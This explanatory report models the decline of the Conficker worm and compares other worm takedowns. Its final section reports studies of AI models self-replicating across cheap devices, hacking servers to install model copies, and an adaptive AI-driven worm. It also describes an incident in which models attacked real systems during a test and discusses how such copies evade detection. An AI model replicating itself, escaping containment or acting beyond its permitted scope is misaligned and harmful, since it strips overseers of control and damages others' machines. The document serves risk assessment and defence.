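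Ageing hardware, by contrast, makes the worm die out sooner. Old disks and power supplies fail, so a thirty-year-old computer is more likely to be scrapped next week than a new one, whereas a constant rate treats the two as equally likely. Few of the PCs that caught Conficker in 2009 will still work in 2045, which probably rules out the 94-year figure for ordinary PCs. This argument is less reliable in industry, where an owner may copy an old disk, including the worm, onto a replacement machine.

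The formula also assumes that infected machines disappear one at a time. The smooth curves suggest that they mostly did until 2014, but one decision can remove the worm from every machine in a plant. If the million machines belonged to 10,000 networks of 100 machines each, and owners cleaned each network all at once at the median rate, the expected time for the worm to die out would fall from 31 years to 21.

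The measured rate of decline is the rate of cleanup minus the rate of reinfection. Predicting the effect of a change in either one requires a model with a separate rate for each.

### Adding reinfection

The usual model for this is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which a cleaned machine can catch the worm again at once:

d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *dI*

Here *I* is the number of infected machines and *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, including the infected ones. Each infected machine would infect *b* others per week if all the rest were clean, and owners clean a proportion *d* of the infected machines each week. The factor (1 − *I*/*N*) is the share of vulnerable machines that are not infected.

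The SIS model assumes that a cleaned machine can be infected again, which fits an office whose technicians remove Conficker but leave the weak passwords in place. The SIR model, which the Delft researchers tried and rejected, assumes that a cleaned machine is immune for good. Conficker falls between the two, since some owners patched their machines and changed their passwords and others did not.

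If *b* is greater than *d*, the worm settles at the level where new infections and cleanups balance. Setting d*I*/d*t* to zero gives

*I* = *N*(1 − *d*/*b*)

With *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.04 a week, 60% of the vulnerable machines are infected at any time (1 − 0.04/0.10). Out of a million, that is 600,000. Owners clean 24,000 of them every week, and the worm infects another 24,000.

More cleanup lowers this level, and so does a smaller pool of vulnerable machines. If owners replace infected and clean machines at the same rate, and *b* and *d* stay the same, the worm keeps its 60% share as the pool shrinks. When half the vulnerable machines are gone, 300,000 of the rest are infected. If the pool shrinks by 0.9% a week, infections also fall by 0.9% a week, and the graph looks like the pure decay above even though the worm is still spreading.

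For a worm that tries random internet addresses, *b* would fall too, because fewer attempts would find a vulnerable machine. If *b* is proportional to the size of the pool, the worm in this example can no longer sustain itself once the pool shrinks to 40% of its original size. Conficker's search of its own local network would be much less affected, because the worm can spread among twenty vulnerable computers in an office just as easily however few remain elsewhere.

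Older malware shows how much the pool matters. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) draws on six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Stoned, a virus that spread on floppy disks, was once the most common in the world. It could infect only disks in a PC's first drive, and it had started out on 5.25-inch disks, so it lost its pool and declined as manufacturers switched that drive to the 3.5-inch size. Jerusalem, which infected program files, declined because Windows 3 often failed to start on a computer running such a virus. The owner then had to get rid of it somehow, which in the model means a higher *d*.

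White and colleagues, who sold antivirus software, said they would have liked to credit it for these declines but could not, because the same programs also detected the viruses that were still spreading. The software did make outbreaks within individual companies smaller.

### The threshold

The worm's fate depends on whether *b* is larger or smaller than *d*. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM introduced this approach to computer viruses in 1991. According to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), they extended models from epidemiology to a directed random graph, a network with randomly placed one-way links between machines. They later found that few known viruses turned up in real incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) says this is partly because many of them were below the threshold.

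If *b* is below *d*, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average before somebody cleans it, and the worm dies out. If *b* is above *d*, a new worm may still die out by chance while it is rare, but once established it can disappear only if cleanups happen to outnumber new infections over a long period.

Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013), in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, set out how the time to extinction depends on the number of vulnerable machines. Below the threshold it grows with log *N*, exactly at the threshold with √*N*, and above it exponentially with *N*. The difference is enormous even for a small office. If every machine starts out infected and owners clean 4% a week (*d* = 0.04), the model gives these average times to extinction:

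| Machines in the office | *b* = 0.02 (below the threshold) | *b* = 0.10 (above it) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 years | 13 years |
| 20 | 2.3 years | 195 years |
| 40 | 2.9 years | about 70,000 years |

An office would replace its forty computers long before 70,000 years had passed. Above the threshold, the worm in practice lasts until somebody changes *b*, *d* or *N*, for instance by fixing the passwords, cleaning every machine at once or replacing the computers.

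Below the threshold, Brightwell and colleagues also give a version of the earlier formula that includes reinfection. If only a small share of the vulnerable machines is infected at the start,

*T* ≈ (ln *I*₀ + 0.577 + ln(1 − *b*/*d*)) / (*d* − *b*)

where *I*₀ is the number infected at the start. With no reinfection (*b* = 0), this is the pure-decay formula. Now suppose that owners clean 9% of a million infected machines a week and the worm replaces 8.1%. The net decline is still 0.9%, but the expected wait falls from 31 years to 26. With so many infections and cleanups, the numbers fluctuate more, and a small population is more likely to hit zero early by chance. Uncertainty about reinfection therefore changes the estimate by only a few years, provided that the worm is below the threshold everywhere and the rates stay constant.

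Smooth curves also fit poorly near the end of a decline. Brightwell and colleagues compare them with the last stages of smallpox, polio and the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, and none fits well. In the example above, once the number of infected machines fell to about ten, it would rise and fall almost at random, possibly for a couple of years.

### When some machines matter more than others

In the basic SIS model, every machine can infect every other equally easily. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, modelled a network in which each machine can infect only its neighbours. An infected machine infects each clean neighbour at rate *β*, and owners clean it at rate *δ*. They represented the network by its adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of linked machines and a 0 for every other pair. The largest eigenvalue of this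 matrix, called the spectral radius *ρ*, measures how well the network carries an infection. If every machine has *k* neighbours, *ρ* is *k*. Hubs, machines with far more links than most, raise *ρ*.

The infection dies out quickly if *δ*/*β* is greater than *ρ*. In a network of *n* machines, the expected time is then at most

(ln *n* + 1) / (*δ* − *βρ*)

which has almost the same form as the pure-decay formula. (The paper's abstract gives this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem itself is correct.) Ganesh and colleagues have a second condition for slow extinction, based on how many links lead out of any group of infected machines. If each group has enough outgoing links per member, the expected lifetime grows exponentially with a power of *n*. For a network in which every machine links to every other, the two conditions meet at essentially the same threshold.

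They are far apart for a star, in which one hub links to *n* machines that have no other links. A separate analysis showed that an infection can last an extremely long time on a star if *β*/*δ* is somewhat above 1/√*n*. With 10,000 machines around the hub, that is about 0.01, so the worm can persist even if it spreads slowly across each link. The hub keeps reinfecting the outer machines, and a few of them stay infected long enough to reinfect the hub after somebody cleans it. A company's file server or backup system can be such a hub for Conficker. But if the hub starts out clean and only a few outer machines are infected, the outbreak almost always dies out quickly.

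In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, took this much further. In a scale-free network, most machines have few links and a small number have a huge number. Their approximation puts the threshold for *λ* = *β*/*δ* at

*λ*c = ⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of links per machine and ⟨*k*²⟩ the average of its square. In an infinitely large scale-free network, the hubs make ⟨*k*²⟩ infinite, so the threshold is zero. However slowly the infection spreads, it never dies out.

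The infection may remain rare, though. In a network averaging six links per machine, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula gives an infected share of about 7% for *λ* = 0.1. If every machine had exactly six links, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 0.17, and the same infection would die out. They thought this could explain why real viruses stayed uncommon for so long. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, typical lifetimes after the first two months were about 14 months for some kinds and 6 to 9 months for others, although antivirus software could usually detect a new virus within weeks.

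*Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions* (2009) proves that the threshold is zero on an even wider class of networks, including some where the approximation above predicts a positive value. This result depends on cleaned machines being open to reinfection. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that these networks have a positive threshold if machines become immune after cleanup, so patching machines as well as removing the worm restores the threshold.

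Real networks are finite, so they have a largest hub. This makes ⟨*k*²⟩ finite and puts the threshold above zero, but the threshold may still be too low to help. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani give a formula for it in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*. For a million machines with six links on average, the formula gives about 0.05, less than a third of the 0.17 for an even network. In some more uneven networks with only 10,000 machines, the threshold is about a tenth of the even network's.

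Protecting the hubs helps much more. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections with *λ* = 0.25. In a network where machines had similar numbers of connections, protecting about 38% of them at random was enough to eradicate the infection. In a scale-free network, random protection failed unless it covered almost every machine, but protecting the most connected 16% worked.

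These results may not apply well to Conficker on the open internet. The scale-free model was meant for viruses that travel by email between people who know each other, whereas Conficker could contact any reachable address directly. It searched for addresses at random, so it spread roughly as if every machine were linked to every other, though a bug and many firewalls limited its reach. The results on hubs are more relevant inside companies, where the worm spread through shared folders and administrators' accounts.

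Conficker infections were also concentrated in a few networks. Shin and colleagues found that two networks, both in China, held 28% of the infected addresses in January 2010, and twenty networks held 53%. These networks were not necessarily hubs, because each belonged to a whole internet provider and its machines may have been no better connected than others. If infected machines were distributed roughly as the addresses were, cleaning all twenty networks would have brought extinction forward by only about a year and a half at the median rate, unless it also reduced infections elsewhere.

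### Which side of the threshold Conficker was on

Conficker was clearly above the threshold while it was growing, which it did until about the end of 2010 in a typical country. The model predicts a steady decline like the one that followed for a worm below the threshold, but a worm above it would produce the same curve if the pool of vulnerable machines were shrinking.

The Delft data offer some evidence against the second explanation. If the shrinking pool of vulnerable machines had determined how fast Conficker declined, the worm should have declined fastest in the countries that replaced Windows XP and Vista fastest. Asghari and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. That result is not decisive, because market share is a crude measure of how many machines were unpatched or had weak passwords.

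After 2010, Conficker was probably below the threshold across the open internet, as patched machines and newer versions of Windows made vulnerable machines harder to find. It was probably still above the threshold in some company and factory networks, since administrators kept finding the worm on machines they had cleaned. If so, the worldwide total would still fall smoothly, because most infected machines were outside those networks. But the 31-year estimate would not apply inside them, where the worm would last until somebody intervened or the old computers were retired.

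To settle the question, researchers would need separate counts of new infections and cleanups. The sinkhole logs may help, because each Conficker bot reported how many machines it had infected. If those counts kept rising during the decline, researchers could use them to estimate *b*, provided they could track each bot as its address changed. Surveys of particular networks would show whether the worm's share of vulnerable machines was falling or holding steady as the number of those machines shrank.

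Partial cleanups would be the most direct test. If technicians clean half the infected machines in an office without patching them or changing any passwords, a worm above the threshold returns to its old level, and one below it keeps declining. Companies have accidentally done many such cleanups, but nobody seems to have collected the results. Yom-Tov, Levy and Rubin note in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* that most earlier comparisons of malware with disease relied on theory and simulation.

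## How other worm populations ended or survived

At the rate the Delft researchers measured, Conficker would take about three decades to die out. Other worms disappeared within months or days, from causes that were mostly absent in Conficker's case.

### Worms with an end date

Code Red II appeared on 4 August 2001 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had patched in June. The worm checked the date on each machine, and from October it restarted the computer instead of spreading. The running worm existed only in memory, so the restart removed it. But the worm had also installed a back door on the disk, which other attackers could still use.

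Welchia appeared in August 2003. Its author apparently meant it as a cure for Blaster, a worm then spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It was programmed to delete itself once the computer's clock reached 2004. In the meantime, it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged company networks.

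A built-in end date stops a worm even on machines that no defender knows about. But it depends on the infected computer's clock, so a machine set to the wrong year can keep spreading the worm. Someone can also edit the code to remove the limit. In March 2003, a version of Code Red II appeared with two bytes changed, which effectively removed the date limit and allowed the worm to spread again among servers that had gone unpatched for almost two years.

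Among Conficker's versions, only E had an end date.

### A worm that damaged its hosts

Witty, released in March 2004, attacked security software from one company, Internet Security Systems, a day after a flaw in it became public. It infected about 12,000 computers, nearly all the vulnerable ones, in roughly 45 minutes. Each copy sent itself to 20,000 random addresses, overwrote a small piece of the disk, and repeated the process. An infected machine could therefore spread the worm for a while before it crashed, and if the disk was damaged enough, the machine would not restart.

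Witty soon disappeared, though perhaps not mainly because it damaged disks. The worm stayed only in memory, so restarting an undamaged machine also removed it, and there were very few machines it could reinfect. The damage also led owners to repair their crashing computers, whereas most owners of a machine with Conficker had no reason to look at it.

### Police use of a botnet's own commands

In April 2011 the FBI got a court order to replace the servers behind Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. When infected computers in the United States contacted the new servers, the servers sent back Coreflood's own command to stop running. Coreflood started again each time a computer restarted, so the servers had to keep repeating the command.

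Contacts from American machines fell by about 90% in under two weeks. Some of that fall was temporary, because a machine on which Coreflood had stopped made no contact until its next restart. The FBI uninstalled the program only for owners who had agreed in writing.

In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that spread by email. German police then used its update channel to send the infected machines a module that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. Police had removed most of the running copies, but Emotet was back by November because its operators still had the code and a reason to release it. They used another botnet, TrickBot, to install it on new machines.

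Both botnets had active operators when the police acted, and neither spread like Conficker. A closer comparison is a USB worm whose operators had abandoned one of its control addresses.

### How the PlugX worm came to delete itself

PlugX lets an outsider control a computer and copy its files. Groups linked to the Chinese state have used it since 2008. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* describes how, in 2020, one of them, Mustang Panda, added the ability to spread through USB sticks to reach networks with no internet connection. Someone who opens an infected stick sees a shortcut. Clicking it opens a hidden folder with the person's own files, so nothing seems wrong, and copies the worm to the computer. The computer then infects other sticks.

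The PlugX worm had a few variants and four known control servers, which infected machines contacted for orders. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, report that their company, the French security firm Sekoia, found in September 2023 that one of these servers no longer seemed to respond. Sekoia acquired the server's internet address for $7. It had expected a few thousand victims, but between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted its sinkhole every day.

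Over six months the total passed 2.5 million addresses. Sekoia later told The Hacker News (2024) that PlugX had affected "several million victims", which may repeat the mistake people made with Conficker's address counts.

Whoever held the address of PlugX's server could make the worm delete itself, using a command already built into it. PlugX encrypted its traffic with a key in two parts, one stored in every copy of the program and the other supplied by the server, so whoever held the address had both. Unlike Conficker, it did not check commands for a signature and would run any command in the right format. A single short reply from the server was enough to delete the worm, and the same reply worked on every machine.

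According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, the command makes PlugX delete the files it created and the settings that start it with Windows. PlugX then writes a small script and stops running, and the script deletes the program and finally itself. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect anything else on the computer.

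This left any USB stick infected, so Aimé and Meslay developed a second method. Six replies from the server could install a program that also removed the worm from any stick plugged in at the time and moved the owner's files back to their usual place. Aimé and Meslay considered this method very intrusive because it rearranged folders and deleted the data that PlugX had collected on the stick. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, the cleanup mostly used the simpler command.

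### The legal basis for deleting it

Sekoia could have sent the removal command to every machine that contacted its server, but this would have meant changing other people's computers without permission, so it left the decision to national authorities. Each participating country gave Sekoia a list of networks to clean, and for three months the server would answer any PlugX request from those networks with the command.

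French prosecutors started their operation on 18 July 2024. 34 countries asked for records of their infected addresses, 22 showed interest in deleting the worm, and ten went ahead.

In the United States, the FBI relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016. A judge can normally authorise searches only within one court district, but this rule allows a single magistrate judge to issue a warrant for remote access to computers in many districts. The investigation must concern damage to computers under the federal hacking law, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts.

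A warrant of this kind authorises search and seizure rather than repair. The FBI agent who applied for the warrant therefore described PlugX as both evidence of a crime and the means of committing it, so that deleting the worm counted as seizing it. The warrant did not let the FBI copy the owners' files or change anything else on their machines.

Owners learned of the operation only afterwards, through their internet providers and public announcements. The agent argued that earlier publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware. This was a weak reason for secrecy, because French prosecutors had announced the same kind of operation in July, a month before the first American warrant.

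The FBI had used the rule before. Warrant papers from the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) cover the removal of web shells, small programs that give hackers remote access, from Microsoft Exchange email servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* concerns home and small-office routers infected with KV Botnet malware. Such warrants remove much of the legal obstacle that frustrated the Conficker Working Group, at least in the United States. They would not have been enough against Conficker, because it accepted only signed code.

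### What the deletion missed

The last American warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but many of them probably belonged to the same machines at different times, so the two figures do not show what share of infected machines the FBI cleaned.

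In December 2024, almost four months after the first warrant, the FBI's agent wrote that "numerous" American computers were still infected and that the rate of disinfection had been consistent. If that means the daily number of deletions had held steady, the FBI was not simply working through a fixed group of machines. Computers that were always online would have received the command in the first few days, so those cleaned later must have been machines that seldom went online, or new infections and reinfections from USB sticks.

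For the ten countries working with Sekoia, the server sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, an average of almost 11 each. Several infected computers may have shared an address, or the same computers may have caught the worm again, but the published totals do not separate the two cases.

Those 5,539 addresses are also only about 6% of the number that contacted Sekoia on a typical day. According to Sekoia, the share was small because the countries that asked for deletion were not the most infected, and some of them listed only a few networks. Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia had the most infections in a one-day sample taken before the cleanup. The operation therefore provides little evidence of how far PlugX would have declined if every country had taken part.

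Even then, the command could not have reached every copy of the worm. A machine without an internet connection never contacts the server, and the worm can survive for years on an unused USB stick. Sekoia also held only one of the four control servers, and Aimé and Meslay had not established the status of the other three. They called the worm's way of spreading "nearly unstoppable". Deletion does not prevent reinfection, so the owner of a cleaned computer can bring the worm back by opening the same infected stick.

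### SQL Slammer

SQL Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft had patched the flaw in its database software that the worm exploited. The worm fitted into one packet of 376 bytes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, most of those vulnerable, within about ten minutes.

Slammer never saved itself to disk, so restarting a server removed it. This made it much easier to remove than Conficker, but an unpatched server could catch it again soon after restarting. In terms of the SIS model, the worm reinfected machines as quickly as their owners cleaned them.

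Slammer's traffic dropped abruptly in March 2011, and nobody has firmly established why. But the security company Check Point reported a new rise in Slammer attacks at the end of 2016, almost 14 years after the outbreak. No count from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

### Why WannaCry is still copying itself

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, but it spread as a worm. Starting on 12 May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at about $1 billion.

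The WannaCry attack stopped after seven hours. Before doing anything else, each copy of the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it quit if the address answered. Nobody owned the address until two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered it that day. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie thinks the worm's creators probably meant the check to detect analysts' test systems, some of which answer requests to any address.

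This kill switch stopped the original worm from both copying itself and encrypting files. Yet Sophos products blocked WannaCry more than 5.1 million times in the last three months of 2018. Mackenzie found 12,481 different files among those detections, and only 40 of the detections were of the original.

Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which caused 97.8% of the detections. Somebody had altered every one to get around the kill switch. Some had a different web address or none, while others skipped the instruction to quit. The changes had been made in the finished program rather than in its source code, so he doubts that the original authors made them.

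All 2,725 files had a second fault. The compressed archive containing WannaCry's encryption program was corrupt, so the files could spread but not encrypt anything. The most common of them had appeared on VirusTotal on 14 May 2017, two days after the outbreak.

The kill switch halted the original WannaCry, and the broken archive made the altered versions mostly harmless to files. This probably helped the altered versions last, because an owner who sees a ransom note knows at once that something is wrong, while a worm that only copies itself can go unnoticed for years. The broken versions also offered some protection, since a working copy of WannaCry skipped any machine that already had the worm.

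The original worm had not disappeared either. Hankins said that the kill switch prevented about 60 million "detonations" in June 2019 alone. The number of infected computers was much smaller, because one machine can trigger the check many times. Even so, the kill switch's address still has to stay online. The switch also fails on a network without internet access, because the worm gets no response and continues.

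Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) gives the latest figures. Between April and June 2026, Kaspersky's products protected 71,860 customers from ransomware, and about 5,100 of them (7.14%) had encountered WannaCry. No other named ransomware family affected as many. These were blocked attacks, not infections, and Kaspersky does not separate working copies from broken ones.

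### Sality and its operator

Sality has been active since at least 2003. It attaches itself to program files, so it is strictly a virus, and CyberInsider describes it as polymorphic, meaning its code changes from copy to copy. Unlike Conficker, it still had an operator sending it new programs more than two decades later. Infected machines passed these programs to one another through a peer-to-peer network, so defenders had no central server to seize.

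On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and police forces in several countries disrupted the Sality botnet. Each infected machine kept a list of others to contact. CyberScoop reports that CrowdStrike manipulated these lists so that the operator permanently lost access to the machines. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) gives the number of these machines as more than 15,000. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* gives a total of over 11 million addresses across Sality's whole lifetime.

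The operation isolated the infected machines, which the Conficker Working Group never managed with version C, but it did not clean them. Sality can still attach itself to other program files without orders, so these computers are now in much the same position as those with Conficker A and B in the spring of 2009. The Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find and clean them, and it is too early to know how well this will work.

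The VPNFilter case suggests that cleaning up infected devices could take years. In May 2018 the FBI and its partners sinkholed VPNFilter, malware that infected routers and similar devices. The Shadowserver Foundation was still sending out daily reports of infected devices in February 2022, according to its *News & Insights*.

### What the survivors have in common

| Malware | Code | Usable delete command | Needed old or unpatched machines | Result |
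|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red II | Fixed, later edited | No, but had an end date | Yes | Original stopped in October 2001; edited version appeared in 2003 |
| Welchia | Fixed | No, but had an end date | Yes | Due to delete itself from January 2004 |
| Witty | Fixed | No | Yes | Gone soon after its release |
| Coreflood | Updated by operators | Yes | No | Shut down in 2011 |
| Emotet | Updated by operators | Yes, sent as an update | No | Uninstalled in April 2021, rebuilt by November |
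| PlugX USB worm | Fixed once abandoned | Yes | No | Partly deleted in 2024; survives on sticks and offline machines |
| SQL Slammer | Fixed | No | Yes | Still attacking in late 2016 |
| WannaCry | Edited by outsiders | No | Yes | Still attacking in 2026 |
| Sality | Changes from copy to copy | None used | Not clear | Cut off from its operator in August 2026 |
| Conficker | Fixed since April 2009 | No, needs a signature | Mostly | Still spreading on industrial networks in 2026 |

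A worm can last without changes to its code. Slammer survived this way for well over a decade, and Conficker survived even longer. The presence of old machines is not enough to explain survival, because Code Red II and Witty also depended on unpatched software but died out. It helps more in explaining where a surviving worm is found.

Delete commands made more difference. Defenders used them to shut down Coreflood and clear Emotet from most machines, and could have removed far more of PlugX if more countries had agreed. But a delete command works only on machines that can receive it, and it does not stop someone from releasing the malware again.

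None of the worms in the table ended just because owners patched and cleaned their computers. When a worm did end quickly, something in its own code helped to end it. In this comparison, Conficker looks fairly typical of worms that saved themselves to disk, caused little visible damage, and had neither an end date nor a delete command that defenders could use. However, only a few well-known worms fit that description, and they are well known partly because they survived.

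### The extinct worms that nobody counts

Selection bias is a serious objection to treating Conficker, Slammer and WannaCry as evidence that worms usually persist. Worms that are still attacking computers keep appearing in security companies' statistics, while those that have stopped drop out and are rarely written about. Even if 99 in 100 worms died out within a year, a list drawn from recent reports would consist almost entirely of survivors.

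Most malware does seem to fail. In the 1990s, IBM found that few known viruses turned up in real incidents. WannaCry shows a similar pattern within a single family. Of Mackenzie's 12,481 files, 12,005 appeared fewer than 100 times each in three months, while the other 476 caused 98.8% of the detections. Even this count leaves out any version that never reached a Sophos customer.

A fairer sample would start with worms chosen for the size of their outbreaks and follow each one until its last sighting. It could draw on Halstead and Righetti's chart of major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023, which is adapted from earlier work. They write that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Nobody seems to have traced what became of them all, so the known cases show that a worm can survive for decades but not how often this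 happens.

The record can also miss surviving worms, because a worm on a closed network would not reach the sensors behind the reports. People assume that Welchia and Witty are extinct because nobody reports them any more. Carhart describes industrial companies finding many worms when they first install monitoring, which suggests that some of the supposedly extinct ones are still running.

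## How removing a replicating AI would differ from removing Conficker

Conficker and the other worms followed instructions that people had written in advance, whereas a worm built around an AI model could work out for itself how to enter a machine and run there. Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, judge in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices.

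### What AI models had managed by late 2026

Zhou and Freeman tested a small model, with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It got inference running, meaning a model loaded and producing output, on eight of nine types of hardware. They expect a population of such copies to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days. But they think stopping it would be difficult, since defenders could not turn off every copy from one place.

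They also ran a model with 26 billion parameters by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word.

A third experiment tested copying from machine to machine on a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate.

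The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits that Zhou and Freeman give for this work. The simulated devices required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound for real devices. They were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, which ran on a separate server. The experiment therefore did not show a complete replicator running on cheap hardware. The forecast for the end of the year is a rough estimate.

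Nobody has shown a small AI model escaping and spreading by itself. Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, objected that the Anthropic researchers' own software had launched the agents and told them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers as agreeing that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But the instruction to spread matters little for removal, because a criminal could give the same instruction, and defenders would face the same copies whoever had started them.

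Small models are still unreliable. Saxton ran one with a billion parameters on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a nonexistent garage light that was not on the list. One evening with one very small model is weak evidence, but replication requires many steps in a row, and one such mistake can end the attempt. Nolan reports that notes partly helped in the Anthropic experiments. When small models left them for later copies, success at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

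A laboratory worm from June 2026 got further on more varied machines. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built it around a downloadable model that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to 61.8% of the network, taking about five days to reach half. Every machine had at least one known weakness and none had active defences, so the trials measured whether the worm could get into machines, not whether it could find vulnerable machines where they are rare or avoid detection.

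In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether AI models could break into a test server and install a working copy of a model on it. Leaving out refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a different, downloadable model in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%, while the best downloadable model copied itself in 33%.

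These results came soon after a 2025 study in which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the component skills of self-replication. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, though they were improving rapidly.

There appears to be no public report of an AI model spreading from machine to machine outside a laboratory. The nearest cases are escapes from tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the test environment was connected to the internet, and the models attacked real systems as though those systems were part of the exercise. Breaking into a system is only one step in replication.

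### The machines it could live on

Conficker's pool of vulnerable Windows machines shrinks as people replace their computers. An AI model is less tied to one operating system but needs much more memory and computing power. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable GPUs. They think finding ones that are also reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory. For now, defenders would therefore have far fewer places to search than they had with Conficker.

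The advantage will probably not last, because each generation of hardware adds machines that can run a capable model. The normal replacement of old computers would therefore help a replicating AI, whereas Stoned, the floppy-disk virus of the early 1990s, declined when manufacturers changed the disk drives it depended on.

Guan and colleagues' worm also used machines that could not run a model. An agent on a camera or an old laptop sent its requests to an infected machine with a GPU, and if that machine went offline, another took over. The researchers conclude that the worm has no single point of failure and that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop it. That seems too strong, because if defenders disabled every machine with a GPU, the rest would have no model to direct them. Cleaning the GPU machines first should therefore achieve much more than cleaning the same number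 of machines at random. But to stop the worm this way, defenders would have to find all of the GPU machines, including any on other networks.

TV boxes can run a model without a GPU, but extremely slowly. Guan and colleagues report that their worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. Suppose an attack takes 300 calls of 500 tokens each. At 0.39 tokens a second, writing those 150,000 tokens would take four and a half days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation of a doubling time of days. Each working copy would also need 15 infected boxes, and losing one would presumably stop that copy until it found a replacement.

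### How visible the copies would be

Most owners of a machine with Conficker had no reason to notice it. SQL Slammer fitted into 376 bytes. A capable AI model takes up gigabytes, and somebody has to send or download all of them for each new copy. The size of the file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. The table assumes four bits, a common degree of compression, and a connection that uploads 20 megabits per second:

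| Parameters | Example | Approximate size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Saxton's model | 0.5 GB | 3 minutes |
| 9 billion | Model in Zhou and Freeman's hardware test | 4.5 GB | 30 minutes |
| 27 billion | Best downloadable model in Air and colleagues' tests | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours |
| 122 billion | Largest downloadable model in the same tests | 61 GB | 7 hours |
| 5 trillion | Some of the largest commercial models, according to Nolan | 2,500 GB | 12 days |

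Real files are often larger. Saxton's took up 768 megabytes, and Air and colleagues' largest was about 119 gigabytes.

The main reason to think that AI copies would be easier to find than Conficker is the signs they would leave. Air and colleagues accept that these include large transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning. An internet provider could notice a home customer uploading 60 gigabytes in a night. A company whose GPUs were running somebody else's model would find its own work slowing down, and many companies track their GPU use because GPUs are expensive. The largest models need data centres, whose operators can switch them off.

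Air and colleagues reply that these signs are hard to act on. Companies that work with AI routinely move large model files and start new model servers. The agents in their tests also varied how they transferred the files and set up each copy, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time they cite for companies to detect an intrusion is 10 days.

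Capable models are also getting smaller. The 27-billion-parameter model in the table replicated more often than the 122-billion-parameter model from an earlier generation. The newer model is 13.5 gigabytes, smaller than many video games, so a provider could hardly treat every transfer of that size as suspicious.

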